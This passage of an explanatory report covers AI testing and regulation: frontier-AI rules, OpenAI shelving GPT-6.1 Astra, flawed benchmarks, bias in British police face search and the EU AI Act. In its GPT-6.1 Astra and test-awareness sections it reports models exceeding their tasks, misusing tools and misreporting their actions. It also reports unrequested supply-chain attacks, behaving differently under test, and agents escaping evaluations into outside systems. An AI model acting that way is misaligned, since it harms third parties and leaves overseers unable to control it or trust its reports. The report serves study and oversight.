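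The Commission can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. But a company does not need the Commission's approval before release. It does its own tests first, and the Commission can check them later. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which obliges it to send a safety framework to the Commission's AI Office.

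California's SB-53 also builds on the companies' frameworks. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework covering the models they use internally as well as those they sell, and allows fines for companies that break theirs. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The law may even encourage companies to be vague, since one that promises a specific test result is easier to fine than one that promises to act "as appropriate".

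The Australian government plans to make frontier AI companies allow independent evaluation of their models. On 10 November 2026 it announced that it would legislate "strong mandatory safety and security protections" for all such companies that wish to operate in the country, according to the ministers' joint statement quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Companies would also have to manage serious risks, maintain security controls during development and deployment, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks, and adapt to new standards as the technology changes. A new regulator would enforce these duties.

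The proposal followed an incident in June, in which an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) got into non-public files linked to an old Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where people with the necessary skills would come from.

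None of this is law yet. The government plans to use the Australian AI Standards, announced earlier in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*. Information Age's *govt to introduce ai data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that the government expected to bring legislation to parliament in early 2027. The law firm Piper Alderman notes in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the November announcement includes no draft bill, no start date and no threshold for which models count as frontier AI. A duty to "allow" evaluation also doesn't settle whether a bad result would block a release.

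American policy on reporting AI incidents is somewhere between voluntary and binding. In October 2026 a White House task force called reporting a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no stated penalty and no means of checking compliance. About a week later the task force's head, Jay Clayton, was still considering mandatory reporting rules, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due by early February 2027. The companies' other commitments come from a White House accord that President Trump described as "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it.

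### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The company had designed the model to do complex tasks with less human help, and had intended to add it to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October.

OpenAI's own staff ran the tests behind the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. It sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking permission, and tried to use outside tools in unsafe ways. It also did not always report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

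The model was also less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. This improvement may be connected to the first problem. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a database, but the agent lacks the password. A lazy agent would give up at once, while a persistent one would look for another way in, which the password may have been meant to prevent. Jain said that the right balance was hard to find. A test that counts only completed tasks would score the persistent agent higher, so developers need a separate test that counts how often an agent breaks limits.

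Outsiders could check almost none of this. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the two evaluations were not named. The press accounts give no scores, number of trials or pass mark. The public knows the version and, roughly, the claim, but not the test method, the acceptance criterion or the uncertainty, all of which Cuneo and colleagues want in any such evidence. Independent researchers could not repeat the tests either, because OpenAI had not released the model.

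The nearest outside evidence concerns the predecessor. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted how often it carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. In such an attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that the real target will later install. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives these results:

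| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

In some runs GPT-6 Astra exceeded its limits even after it was explicitly told that anything not listed was out of bounds. Sometimes it wrote in its reasoning that an action was outside the limits, then justified it, for example as harmless. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off during these tests, so the 29.2% figure does not estimate how often customers would see such behaviour. All the targets were simulated.

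AISI used a smaller set of tests for GPT-5.5, so the model's result of zero needs to be interpreted with care. A result of zero over fewer than about 46 independent runs would still be compatible with a true rate of 6.3%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Repeated runs of one scenario are not fully independent, so more runs could be needed to rule out that rate.

OpenAI's decision shows that an internal test can stop a commercially important release. The company gave up a launch that was only weeks away, and announced this the day before its annual developer conference. But OpenAI also designed the tests, set the pass mark and judged the result. If GPT-6.1 Astra had narrowly passed, the public could not have known how close it came to failing.

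### Recognising a test, and escaping from one

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and AISI acknowledged that awareness of the simulation could have influenced GPT-6 Astra.

If a model recognises an evaluation, it is hard to know whether the test underestimates or overestimates the danger. The model might follow its instructions more carefully than it otherwise would, or it might treat an attack as harmless because the target is not real. Adding more runs does not help, since every run has the same bias. AISI still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions, which is fair, because the instructions applied in the simulation too.

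More realistic tests would make recognition less likely, but they risk reaching real systems, as several tests did in 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation, took over outside accounts and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident involved more than 1,000 agents. During testing, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's public website, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised.

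In a separate case, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools.

Developers therefore have to trade safety against realism when they test an agent. Without a connection to the outside world, the agent can do little damage, but its surroundings may look artificial. It is more likely to behave normally if it has real websites and accounts, but it can then do real harm if it misbehaves. Waymo could keep a faulty car on a closed track, whereas an agent may find a way out of its test environment that its testers did not know about. Safety rules that apply only from the day of release would not cover such accidents. The Australian proposal would also cover development, and California's law extends to models that companies use internally.

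### How wrong answers distort a score

Many tests of general-purpose models are simpler than these simulations. The model answers a set of questions, known as a benchmark, and its score is the share of answers that match an answer key. The quality of this test data matters as much as the quality of training data.

Take a benchmark of 1,000 questions whose key is wrong for 50 of them, or 5%. A model that answers everything correctly will lose those 50 marks and score 95%. If a is the model's accuracy on the sound questions, e is the share with wrong keys, and the model never happens to give the same wrong answer as the key, then

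score = (1 − e) × a

If a share e of the answers in the key are wrong, a model can score above 1 − e only by matching some of those wrong answers. The table compares four models. Model D was trained on part of the answer key and memorised 40 of the key's wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy on the 950 sound questions | Wrong keys memorised | Marks out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0 | 950 |
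| B | 98% | 0 | 931 |
| C | 96% | 0 | 912 |
| D | 94% | 40 | 933 |

Model B makes half as many mistakes as model C, but the benchmark marks 69 of B's answers wrong and 88 of C's, so B seems to make only about a fifth fewer. Of B's 69, 50 were marked wrong because of faults in the answer key. Model D is the least accurate of the four models but still scores higher than B.

Testers rarely know exactly how many answer keys are wrong, which makes the result even less certain. If the share could be anything from 3% to 7%, a score of 93% could come from a model with an accuracy of 96% or from a perfect one. This uncertainty hardly matters when the best models score 40%, but it matters a great deal when they score above 90%, because the faults in the test then outnumber the models' remaining mistakes.

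Such a benchmark also cannot show that failures are rare. On 300 questions drawn from it, a model that answered every question correctly would still be marked wrong on 15 of them on average, and its chance of a full score would be about one in 96 million. A full score would therefore suggest that the model had seen the answer key.

### SWE-bench and FrontierMath

Real benchmarks have had worse faults than the one in this example. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the project's code, and writes a fix. Automated tests then run the repaired program to check whether the fix works. The benchmark is called "Verified" because software developers screened the problems.

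In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the set's problems, which models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had faulty checks that rejected correct repairs. Those problems make up about 16% of the whole set. If their checks rejected every correct repair, a perfect programmer would score no more than about 84%. The real maximum is probably somewhat higher, because a faulty check may reject one correct repair and accept another.

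The 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit the ones that looked suspicious. This method is efficient for finding checks that are too strict but poor for finding ones that are too lenient, because a model that passes with a bad repair doesn't attract attention. Correcting the faults found by auditing only failures will therefore tend to raise scores. Auditing a random sample as well would avoid this. If 100 randomly chosen problems were all sound, the rule of three would put the share of faulty ones below about 3%.

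OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. The projects are public, so their code and later fixes can easily end up in training data. A high score may then reflect memory, as with model D. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring programming ability. Newer benchmarks need the same scrutiny, and OpenAI has also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder set.

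Test sets written by experts can still contain many errors. FrontierMath, maintained by the research institute Epoch AI, is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. Hard problems are particularly prone to such errors because few people can check the answers. Developers also need hard problems most once models have mastered the easier ones.

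Publishing a benchmark lets outsiders find its mistakes but also lets the answers leak into training data. Keeping it private prevents the leaks but means the public must rely on the owner to get the answers right. A reasonable compromise is to publish some of the problems, keep comparable ones private, and have independent experts check both. A model that does much better on the public problems than on the private ones was probably trained on them.

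Safety tests also need a kind of answer key, because a person or program has to decide whether each run broke the rules. When violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones, as they did with the sepsis alarm. Suppose a model exceeds its limits in one run out of 1,000, and an automated grader catches every violation but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. In 10,000 runs, it will flag 10 real violations and about 100 false ones. The measured violation rate will be 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Human reviewers could correct this by reading the 110 flagged runs. They would find it much harder to correct a grader that relied on the model's own account of its actions, because that account could be wrong. Inaccurate accounts were one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

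## Police face search in Britain: accuracy that differs between groups

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. British police use a face search program to look for suspects, and it returns false matches far more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. Police chiefs learned this in September 2024, and it became public in December 2025.

### How a face search works

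Police often have a picture of a suspect, for example from a shop camera or a video doorbell, but no name. A trained operator enters this picture, the probe image, into the search program. The program turns the face into a list of numbers. Two photographs of the same person usually give similar lists. The program compares the probe image's list with the list for every photograph in a gallery of known people and gives each pair a similarity score. The operator then sees the photographs that score above a set threshold, highest first.

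British police search for faces in the Police National Database, which contains about 19 million photographs of people in police custody. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The police call this retrospective facial recognition. Live facial recognition, by contrast, uses street cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist.

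The program can make two kinds of error. If the suspect is in the gallery, it may fail to return the right photograph. The true positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return the right photograph. If the suspect is not in the gallery, any photograph the program returns is a false match. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return at least one photograph. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so the police get fewer false matches but miss more suspects.

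### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, to test the database's face search program, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the test.

NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. The photographs included custody-style portraits, selfies, and pictures taken with a phone and an ordinary camera. The gallery held about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The gallery also included a photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, but not in another 3,914.

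With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, and the program did almost equally well for every group. But without a threshold, it also returns candidates when the right person isn't in the database searched. The table shows the results at five thresholds.

| Threshold | People missed per 1,000 searches, if in the gallery | False matches per 1,000 searches, if not in the gallery |
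|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds 71 more of every 1,000 people who are in the gallery, and adds 27 false matches per 1,000 searches for people who are not. Lowering it again to 0.70 finds only eight more people per 1,000 and adds another 299 false matches.

At 0.90, there were no false matches in 3,914 searches. If the searches were independent, the rule of three would put the false positive rate below about 0.08%. However, they involved only 401 people, so they were not independent, and counting people instead of photographs gives a bound of about 0.75%.

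### False matches per 10,000 searches

The next table uses NPL's false positive rates to show how many of 10,000 searches would return a wrong person if none of the people in the probe images were in the gallery.

| Person in the probe image | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0 | 0 | 160 | 840 |
| White women | 0 | 10 | 320 | 1,490 |
| Black men | 0 | 40 | 620 | 2,680 |
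| Black women | 120 | 990 | 3,850 | 7,160 |
| Asian men | 40 | 530 | 1,580 | 3,860 |
| Asian women | 0 | 300 | 2,090 | 4,800 |
| All white people | 0 | 4 | 240 | 1,160 |
| All Black people | 60 | 550 | 2,370 | 5,100 |
| All Asian people | 20 | 400 | 1,860 | 4,370 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the program returned false matches almost 100 times as often for Black women as for white women. Newspapers quoted this ratio widely, but it is not very reliable, because the rate for white women seems to rest on about one false match. At a threshold of 0.70, the ratio falls to about 5, but the gap between the two groups grows from 980 false matches to 5,670. The difference between the groups is much too large to be chance. False positive rates also differed by age. At 0.80, the rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for people over 41.

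These results seem to contradict *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, a February 2026 article in The Conversation by researchers who study public attitudes to the technology. They wrote that the systems now used in Britain are no less accurate for non-white faces, and cited NPL's figure of 99% correct identifications. They are right about finding people who are in the gallery, but a program can find members of every group equally well and still return many more innocent people from some groups than from others.

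A false match mainly harms the person wrongly matched from the gallery, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the probe image, whom the police want to find anyway. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnicity. NPL therefore estimated who would rank first in false matches if the mix of probe images followed arrests from 2020 to 2022. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would make up 27% of these people, compared with about 7% of arrests in the six groups. Black women would make up 9%, compared with 1% of arrests, and white men 29%, compared with 69%.

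### The threshold goes up and comes down again

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. After learning of the bias, the council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the differences between groups but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave "results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision a month later. *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, a Biometric Update article summarising a November 2026 inspection, dates both changes to November 2024.

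Nobody would have predicted such a steep fall from NPL's test results. Even at a threshold of 0.90, the program found 92% of the people who were in the gallery. If it did as well in real searches, and the new threshold was no higher than 0.90, then at most about 15% of the probe images showed somebody in the gallery, because only 14% of searches returned anyone. In that case, of the 56 searches in every 100 that had previously produced a possible match, at least 41, or nearly three quarters, would have returned only the wrong people.

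The other explanation is that real probe images are worse than NPL's. A blurred picture of the right person gets a lower score than a sharp one, so a higher threshold would remove many true matches as well. The forces' complaint would then be justified. Both explanations are probably partly true. The police could check by counting the matches investigators later confirmed at each threshold, but inspectors found that forces often lacked the records to judge how well the searches worked.

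The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use now. But the Home Office said that at the operational setting the program finds over 99% of people in the gallery. In NPL's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where at least 990 in 10,000 searches for Black women would return a wrong person. The Home Office described this as a greater likelihood of error "in a limited set of circumstances".

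Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner at the ICO, the data protection regulator, said her office had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), she called this "disappointing" because the office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

### Good photographs in the test, poor ones in use

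The National Physical Laboratory's (NPL's) pictures were much better than most of those police have to work with. The photographers retook phone pictures if they were out of focus or the volunteer's eyes were closed. Lighting and backgrounds varied, but the faces were large, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. None of the pictures came from CCTV. NPL warned that image quality affects the scores and that police might need to adjust the threshold to suit their pictures.

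Operators have searched with blurred pictures and pictures that contain several faces, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, which relays a Guardian report on the inspection. Even in the laboratory, a small face in the background sometimes led to a false match. NPL's staff dealt with a few such results by marking the eyes by hand and searching again. A police operator can do the same, but only after noticing that something is wrong.

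Essex Police has some evidence of how much results can differ between tests and the street, although it concerns live recognition and a different company's program, made by Corsight. NPL found that this program recognised 89% of people on a watchlist. In an experiment with paid actors in Essex, studied by University of Cambridge researchers, it recognised only 50.7% at the same threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The two tests probably differed in other ways too, so image quality may not explain the whole gap.

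Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the Cambridge study found the program significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others, while NPL judged the differences between groups in its own test too small to be significant. Before either study, Essex Police had relied on a threshold from NPL's test of another company's program. Scores from different programs are not comparable, so that threshold did not apply to the program Essex was using.

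A police system could reject unreadable photographs. After auditing five forces, the ICO recommended that police set standards for image quality and check accuracy regularly. The forces accepted 93 of its 107 recommendations in full and the other 14 in part, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*.

### Where the differences may come from

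Many researchers suspect that unbalanced training data is a cause of these differences. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, and found that the programs made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. They also showed that widely used collections of face photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. A face search program trained on few photographs of Black women may learn too little about how their faces differ, and so give a high similarity score to photographs of two different women.

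In 2019, NIST followed with a large study of face matching, which found that many algorithms produced more false matches for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones. Some algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter, since those developers probably had more such faces to train on. In 2020, soon after these findings, Cognitec released the version that British police use, and it has updated the software several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. NPL examined the finished program, not its training data, so its test cannot confirm that training data explain such differences.

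Poor lighting could also add to the differences in police work, because cameras often record less detail in dark skin under poor light. Image quality cannot explain much of NPL's result, because Black men and Black women posed for the same kinds of pictures. At a threshold of 0.80, the program still returned 40 false matches per 10,000 searches for the men and 990 for the women.

The make-up of the gallery matters because each additional photograph of someone from a person's own group is another chance of a false match. NPL's gallery was balanced, so an imbalance there could not have caused the differences it found. The national database is about 100 times as large and is not balanced. If it resembles the arrest figures, it contains roughly 190,000 photographs of Black women, six times as many as in NPL's gallery, and about 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many. Unless the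 program adjusts its scores for gallery size, every group would have more false matches than in the test, and the gap between groups might be narrower. The numbers per 10,000 searches are therefore a fair comparison of how the program performs on different groups' faces, but a poor forecast of how often police searches produce false matches.

Inspectors found that the gallery also included custody photographs that police should have deleted. Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, estimated in 2023 that the database held "probably several million" unlawful images, according to Computer Weekly. People whose images are kept unlawfully remain at risk of false matches.

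Newer algorithms make fewer errors. The Conversation's article reports that the 16 algorithms at the top of NIST's current ranking miss fewer than 1% of people when their false positive rate is held at 0.3%. But these are overall rates, and the rate for one group can be much higher. At a threshold of 0.85, Cognitec's old program had a false positive rate of 0.2% overall and 1.2% for Black women. A buyer would also have to ask for NIST's results by group.

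### Whether officers catch the mistakes

The main argument for the police is that people, not the program, make every decision. The operator compares the faces by eye, and an investigator checks them again and must then find other evidence before acting. If this works, a false match takes up a few minutes of an officer's time, and a low threshold is sensible because a missed match could leave a rapist at large. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a statement from the police inspectorate HMICFRS, calls the searches a valuable and proportionate tool when officers use them appropriately. The searches also save the police from publishing suspects' pictures in the press.

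NPL did not test these human checks, which are difficult. The program picks the faces most like the suspect's from a gallery of millions, so the wrong people it shows the operator are likely to be the hardest to rule out.

The inspectors found that experienced investigators generally understood the program's limits. Some less experienced colleagues did not know that a match is intelligence, not evidence, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a match. In a Home Office survey of 779 users, about a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match is evidence. Only 13% of eligible users answered, so the true share could be quite different.

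Each force is supposed to audit 1% of its searches. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* gives the inspectors' count for the 43 forces in England and Wales. Two had audited the required number and ten more than that. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors without access to the database, and 22 had sent incomplete figures or none.

Records like these make it hard to know how often the checks fail. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. A year later, the inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. The New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) describes the arrest of Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton, after Thames Valley Police's software matched him to footage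 of a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, says police held him for nine hours. His case shows that a false match can get past everyone who is supposed to stop it, though not how common such errors are.

Critics also object to how the police made the choice. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, asked whether facial recognition "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. Big Brother Watch accepts that these searches may have a place, with limits like those on DNA and fingerprints, but not at the current settings.

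The police went back to a low threshold because they were getting fewer leads, but they didn't show how many of those leads had been correct. They may still be right that a low threshold solves more crimes. Under the 2022 policy paper, regulators were expected to set thresholds of this kind, but the police set their own and kept it secret.

### The replacement and the proposed law

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the company Idemia for a national face-matching service. It planned operational tests for early 2026, but by November it expected to make the algorithm available to police forces in 2027. Until then, forces continue to use Cognitec's algorithm.

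NPL has also tested the new algorithm, and the Home Office reports that police can use it "at settings with no significant demographic variation". The old algorithm had such a setting for false matches. At a threshold of 0.85, NPL found no significant difference between groups. If the new algorithm finds too few true matches from poor pictures at the settings the Home Office describes, forces will have the same reason to lower the threshold as they did in 2024.

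On 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised a law on police use of facial recognition, with an independent watchdog. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the watchdog would be able to pause deployments, and that police would have to show evidence from independent tests that a system does not discriminate by age, sex or race. For the national database, the testing rule would achieve little unless it also covered the threshold, because the same program can pass at 0.85 and fail at 0.80.

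Big Brother Watch considers the plan too weak because it relies on codes of practice that offer little legal accountability if the police break them. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November but wanted several questions answered before the bill reaches Parliament. According to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*, these include who will decide whether a particular use of the technology is effective and acceptable, and whether the new watchdog will have enough money and expertise.

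## The EU AI Act's rules on data and testing

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is much broader than Britain's promise to make police forces show independent test results before they use facial recognition. It obliges the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, in fields from medicine to recruitment, to use suitable data and to test each system against limits they have set in advance. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system, largely because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late.

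### Risk classes

The Act keeps its rules proportionate by sorting systems according to their use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. For some others it requires openness, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. The duties on data and testing apply to high-risk systems, but not to most other software, such as a supermarket's fruit scale.

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under EU law, as many medical devices and lifts do. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), that list covers recruitment, credit checks, life and health insurance, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The list would cover the British police's face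 search program if a police force in the EU used it.

Cars and aircraft are treated separately. Each sector's own rules have to incorporate the Act's requirements, as EASA has begun to do for aviation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July law amending the Act, extended this approach to machinery.

These classes depend on how much harm a failure could do, and hardly at all on how many people it could affect. A program that screens applicants for one firm with 20 vacancies a year is in the same class as one that screens millions. Providers can treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as converting files. They must document that judgement and register the system. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, so a program that scores job applicants remains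 high-risk.

### Testing against a limit set in advance

Article 9 applies to the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The provider must identify reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, then reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before the system goes on sale, the provider must also test it "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose.

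A metric is what the tester measures. For a CV-screening program, it could be the share of qualified applicants whom the program wrongly rejects. A threshold is the worst acceptable result, say 10%. The Act does not define "probabilistic", but the sensible reading is that the threshold should allow for chance. A provider might require the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate to be below 10%. In a test on 500 qualified applicants, a measured rate of 9% would fail, because the upper bound would be about 11%.

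Fixing the metric and threshold in advance stops a provider from trying several measures and keeping the most flattering one. The Swedish screening researchers also set their threshold in advance, a 20% limit on any rise in interval cancers. Outsiders can read about that limit, but a provider may keep its metric and threshold in its files.

The Act requires the company selling the product to choose a numerical threshold, but does not specify how low it must be. This is an improvement on the British policy paper, which left the choice to regulators and did not require them to make it. China has set some numerical limits itself.

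Article 15 covers roughly what the British principle called functioning, resilience and security. A high-risk system needs an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, though the Act again sets no minimum figures. The provider has to state the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions, so a hospital buying a sepsis alarm would at least know what the company had measured. Robustness measures can include backup systems and a safe way to fail. Systems that keep learning after release need protection against feedback loops, in which their own past outputs distort what they learn next. Security measures must address attacks specific to AI, such as inputs designed to cause mistakes.

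### Who checks the results

In a conformity assessment, a provider shows that its product meets the law before selling it. Under Article 43, providers of most Annex III systems carry out this assessment themselves, and no outsider has to examine the system first. For example, the maker of a CV-screening program checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.

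Outside assessors, called notified bodies, assess some biometric systems, as well as products whose own safety laws require outside assessment. A provider can choose to assess its biometric system itself if it has fully followed harmonised standards. These are European technical standards, and providers who follow them are presumed to comply once the EU has cited the standards in its Official Journal. Where no such standards exist, the provider must use a notified body. If the system is for police or immigration authorities, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

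The Act's preamble gives a practical reason for relying so much on self-assessment. Professional certifiers have experience with product safety, but the risks in areas such as recruitment are different, so legislators limited the certifiers' role at first. That is a reasonable response to a shortage of qualified assessors, but a company that defines, runs and judges a test of its own product still has a conflict of interest.

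Even an honest company can choose a test that makes its product look better than it is, as Epic did when it used hospital bills to identify sepsis. A company assessing its own system could easily make the same mistake. Under the Act, supervisors can demand the documentation and, where necessary, the data, so they may find the mistake later. A provider that has broken its duties risks the same maximum fine as the maker of a general-purpose model.

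A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. If the system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. This resembles the American plans for updates to medical devices and has the same weakness, since both depend on the quality of the first assessment.

### What Article 10 requires of data

Article 10 applies to training, validation and test data. If developers build a system without training a model, for example from written rules, the article covers only the test data.

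The article begins with how the provider manages its data. Among other things, the provider must consider where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, whether there are enough, what biases they could contain and which gaps need filling. It must also state its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This may be the most useful duty in the article, though it is easy to overlook.

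The next paragraph lists the qualities of the data themselves. The European Commission's 2021 proposal was stricter than the law that followed.

| Quality | 2021 proposal | Current law |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Relevant | Relevant |
| Representativeness | Representative | Sufficiently representative |
| Errors | Free of errors | Free of errors "to the best extent possible" |
| Completeness | Complete | Complete "to the best extent possible", in view of the intended purpose |

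Read literally, the 2021 wording would have made almost every large data set unlawful, since even the specialists who wrote FrontierMath's problems made many errors. In December 2022 the Council, representing member governments, added "to the best extent possible", saying it wanted the requirements to be more technically feasible and less burdensome. Parliament proposed "sufficiently representative" in 2023, and the final text includes both phrases.

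The European Commission's web page *Article 10* contains the amended text, but the summary at the top, which has no legal force, still includes a requirement for data "free of errors".

"To the best extent possible" leaves room for argument about how much a provider must spend on finding errors. A provider could probably find nearly every wrong label if it paid three people to check each one. A sensible standard would depend on what the data are for. A few wrong labels among 50,000 training examples may do little damage, but wrong labels in a test set distort the score. Article 10 sets the same standard for training and test data, so providers have to make this distinction themselves.

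The wording also leaves room for privacy. According to the Act's preamble, the duty to seek complete and error-free data should not prevent a company from deliberately blurring some details to protect the people in the data, even though this makes the data less exact.

Whether a data set is "complete" depends on the system's intended purpose. The data for a program that screens nurses' CVs can leave out pilots, but must include nurses who trained abroad if hospitals will use the program to assess them. The provider may combine several data sets to meet the requirements, so a set of recent applications from one country can fill gaps in an older set from another.

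### The place and setting of use

Article 10 also requires data to reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. For example, a CV-screening program trained on applications to large German manufacturers may not meet this requirement if it is sold to small Portuguese hotels.

The program could have worked well in Germany and still be unsuitable for the hotel. The geographical setting has changed, because Portuguese schools award different qualifications. The context has changed too, since a hotel may care more about languages than about a degree. Behaviour may differ if many hotel applicants use a chatbot to write their CVs. The function could also differ if the manufacturers used the score to decide whom to interview first, while the hotel rejects everyone below a certain score without reading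 their applications.

This goes further than the British call for "contextualised" data, because the provider must make sure that the data's origin suits the setting where the system will be used, not just record it. Employers have a smaller duty. If they control the program's inputs, they must ensure that those inputs are relevant and sufficiently representative for its purpose.

A provider that builds on someone else's general-purpose model may be unable to check much of this. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on questions that such a provider should answer, in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They describe a program that extracts facts from each CV, turns them into numbers, scores them against the job description and makes a shortlist, leaving the final decision to a person.

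An outside company's model may do several of these steps, but the provider of the finished program is responsible for showing that the program complies. Punzi and colleagues point out that the model's maker may keep the necessary information secret. The July 2026 amendments require a written agreement between the two companies on the information and technical access the provider needs. Free, open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, but general-purpose models are not. An agreement helps only if the model's maker knows what is in its data. Even without that information, the provider can test the finished program on applications like those it will receive.

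### When the data measure the wrong thing

A well-known example of irrelevant labels comes from American healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that helped a large hospital decide which patients needed extra care, such as more time with nurses. The program did not use race as an input. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great medical need.

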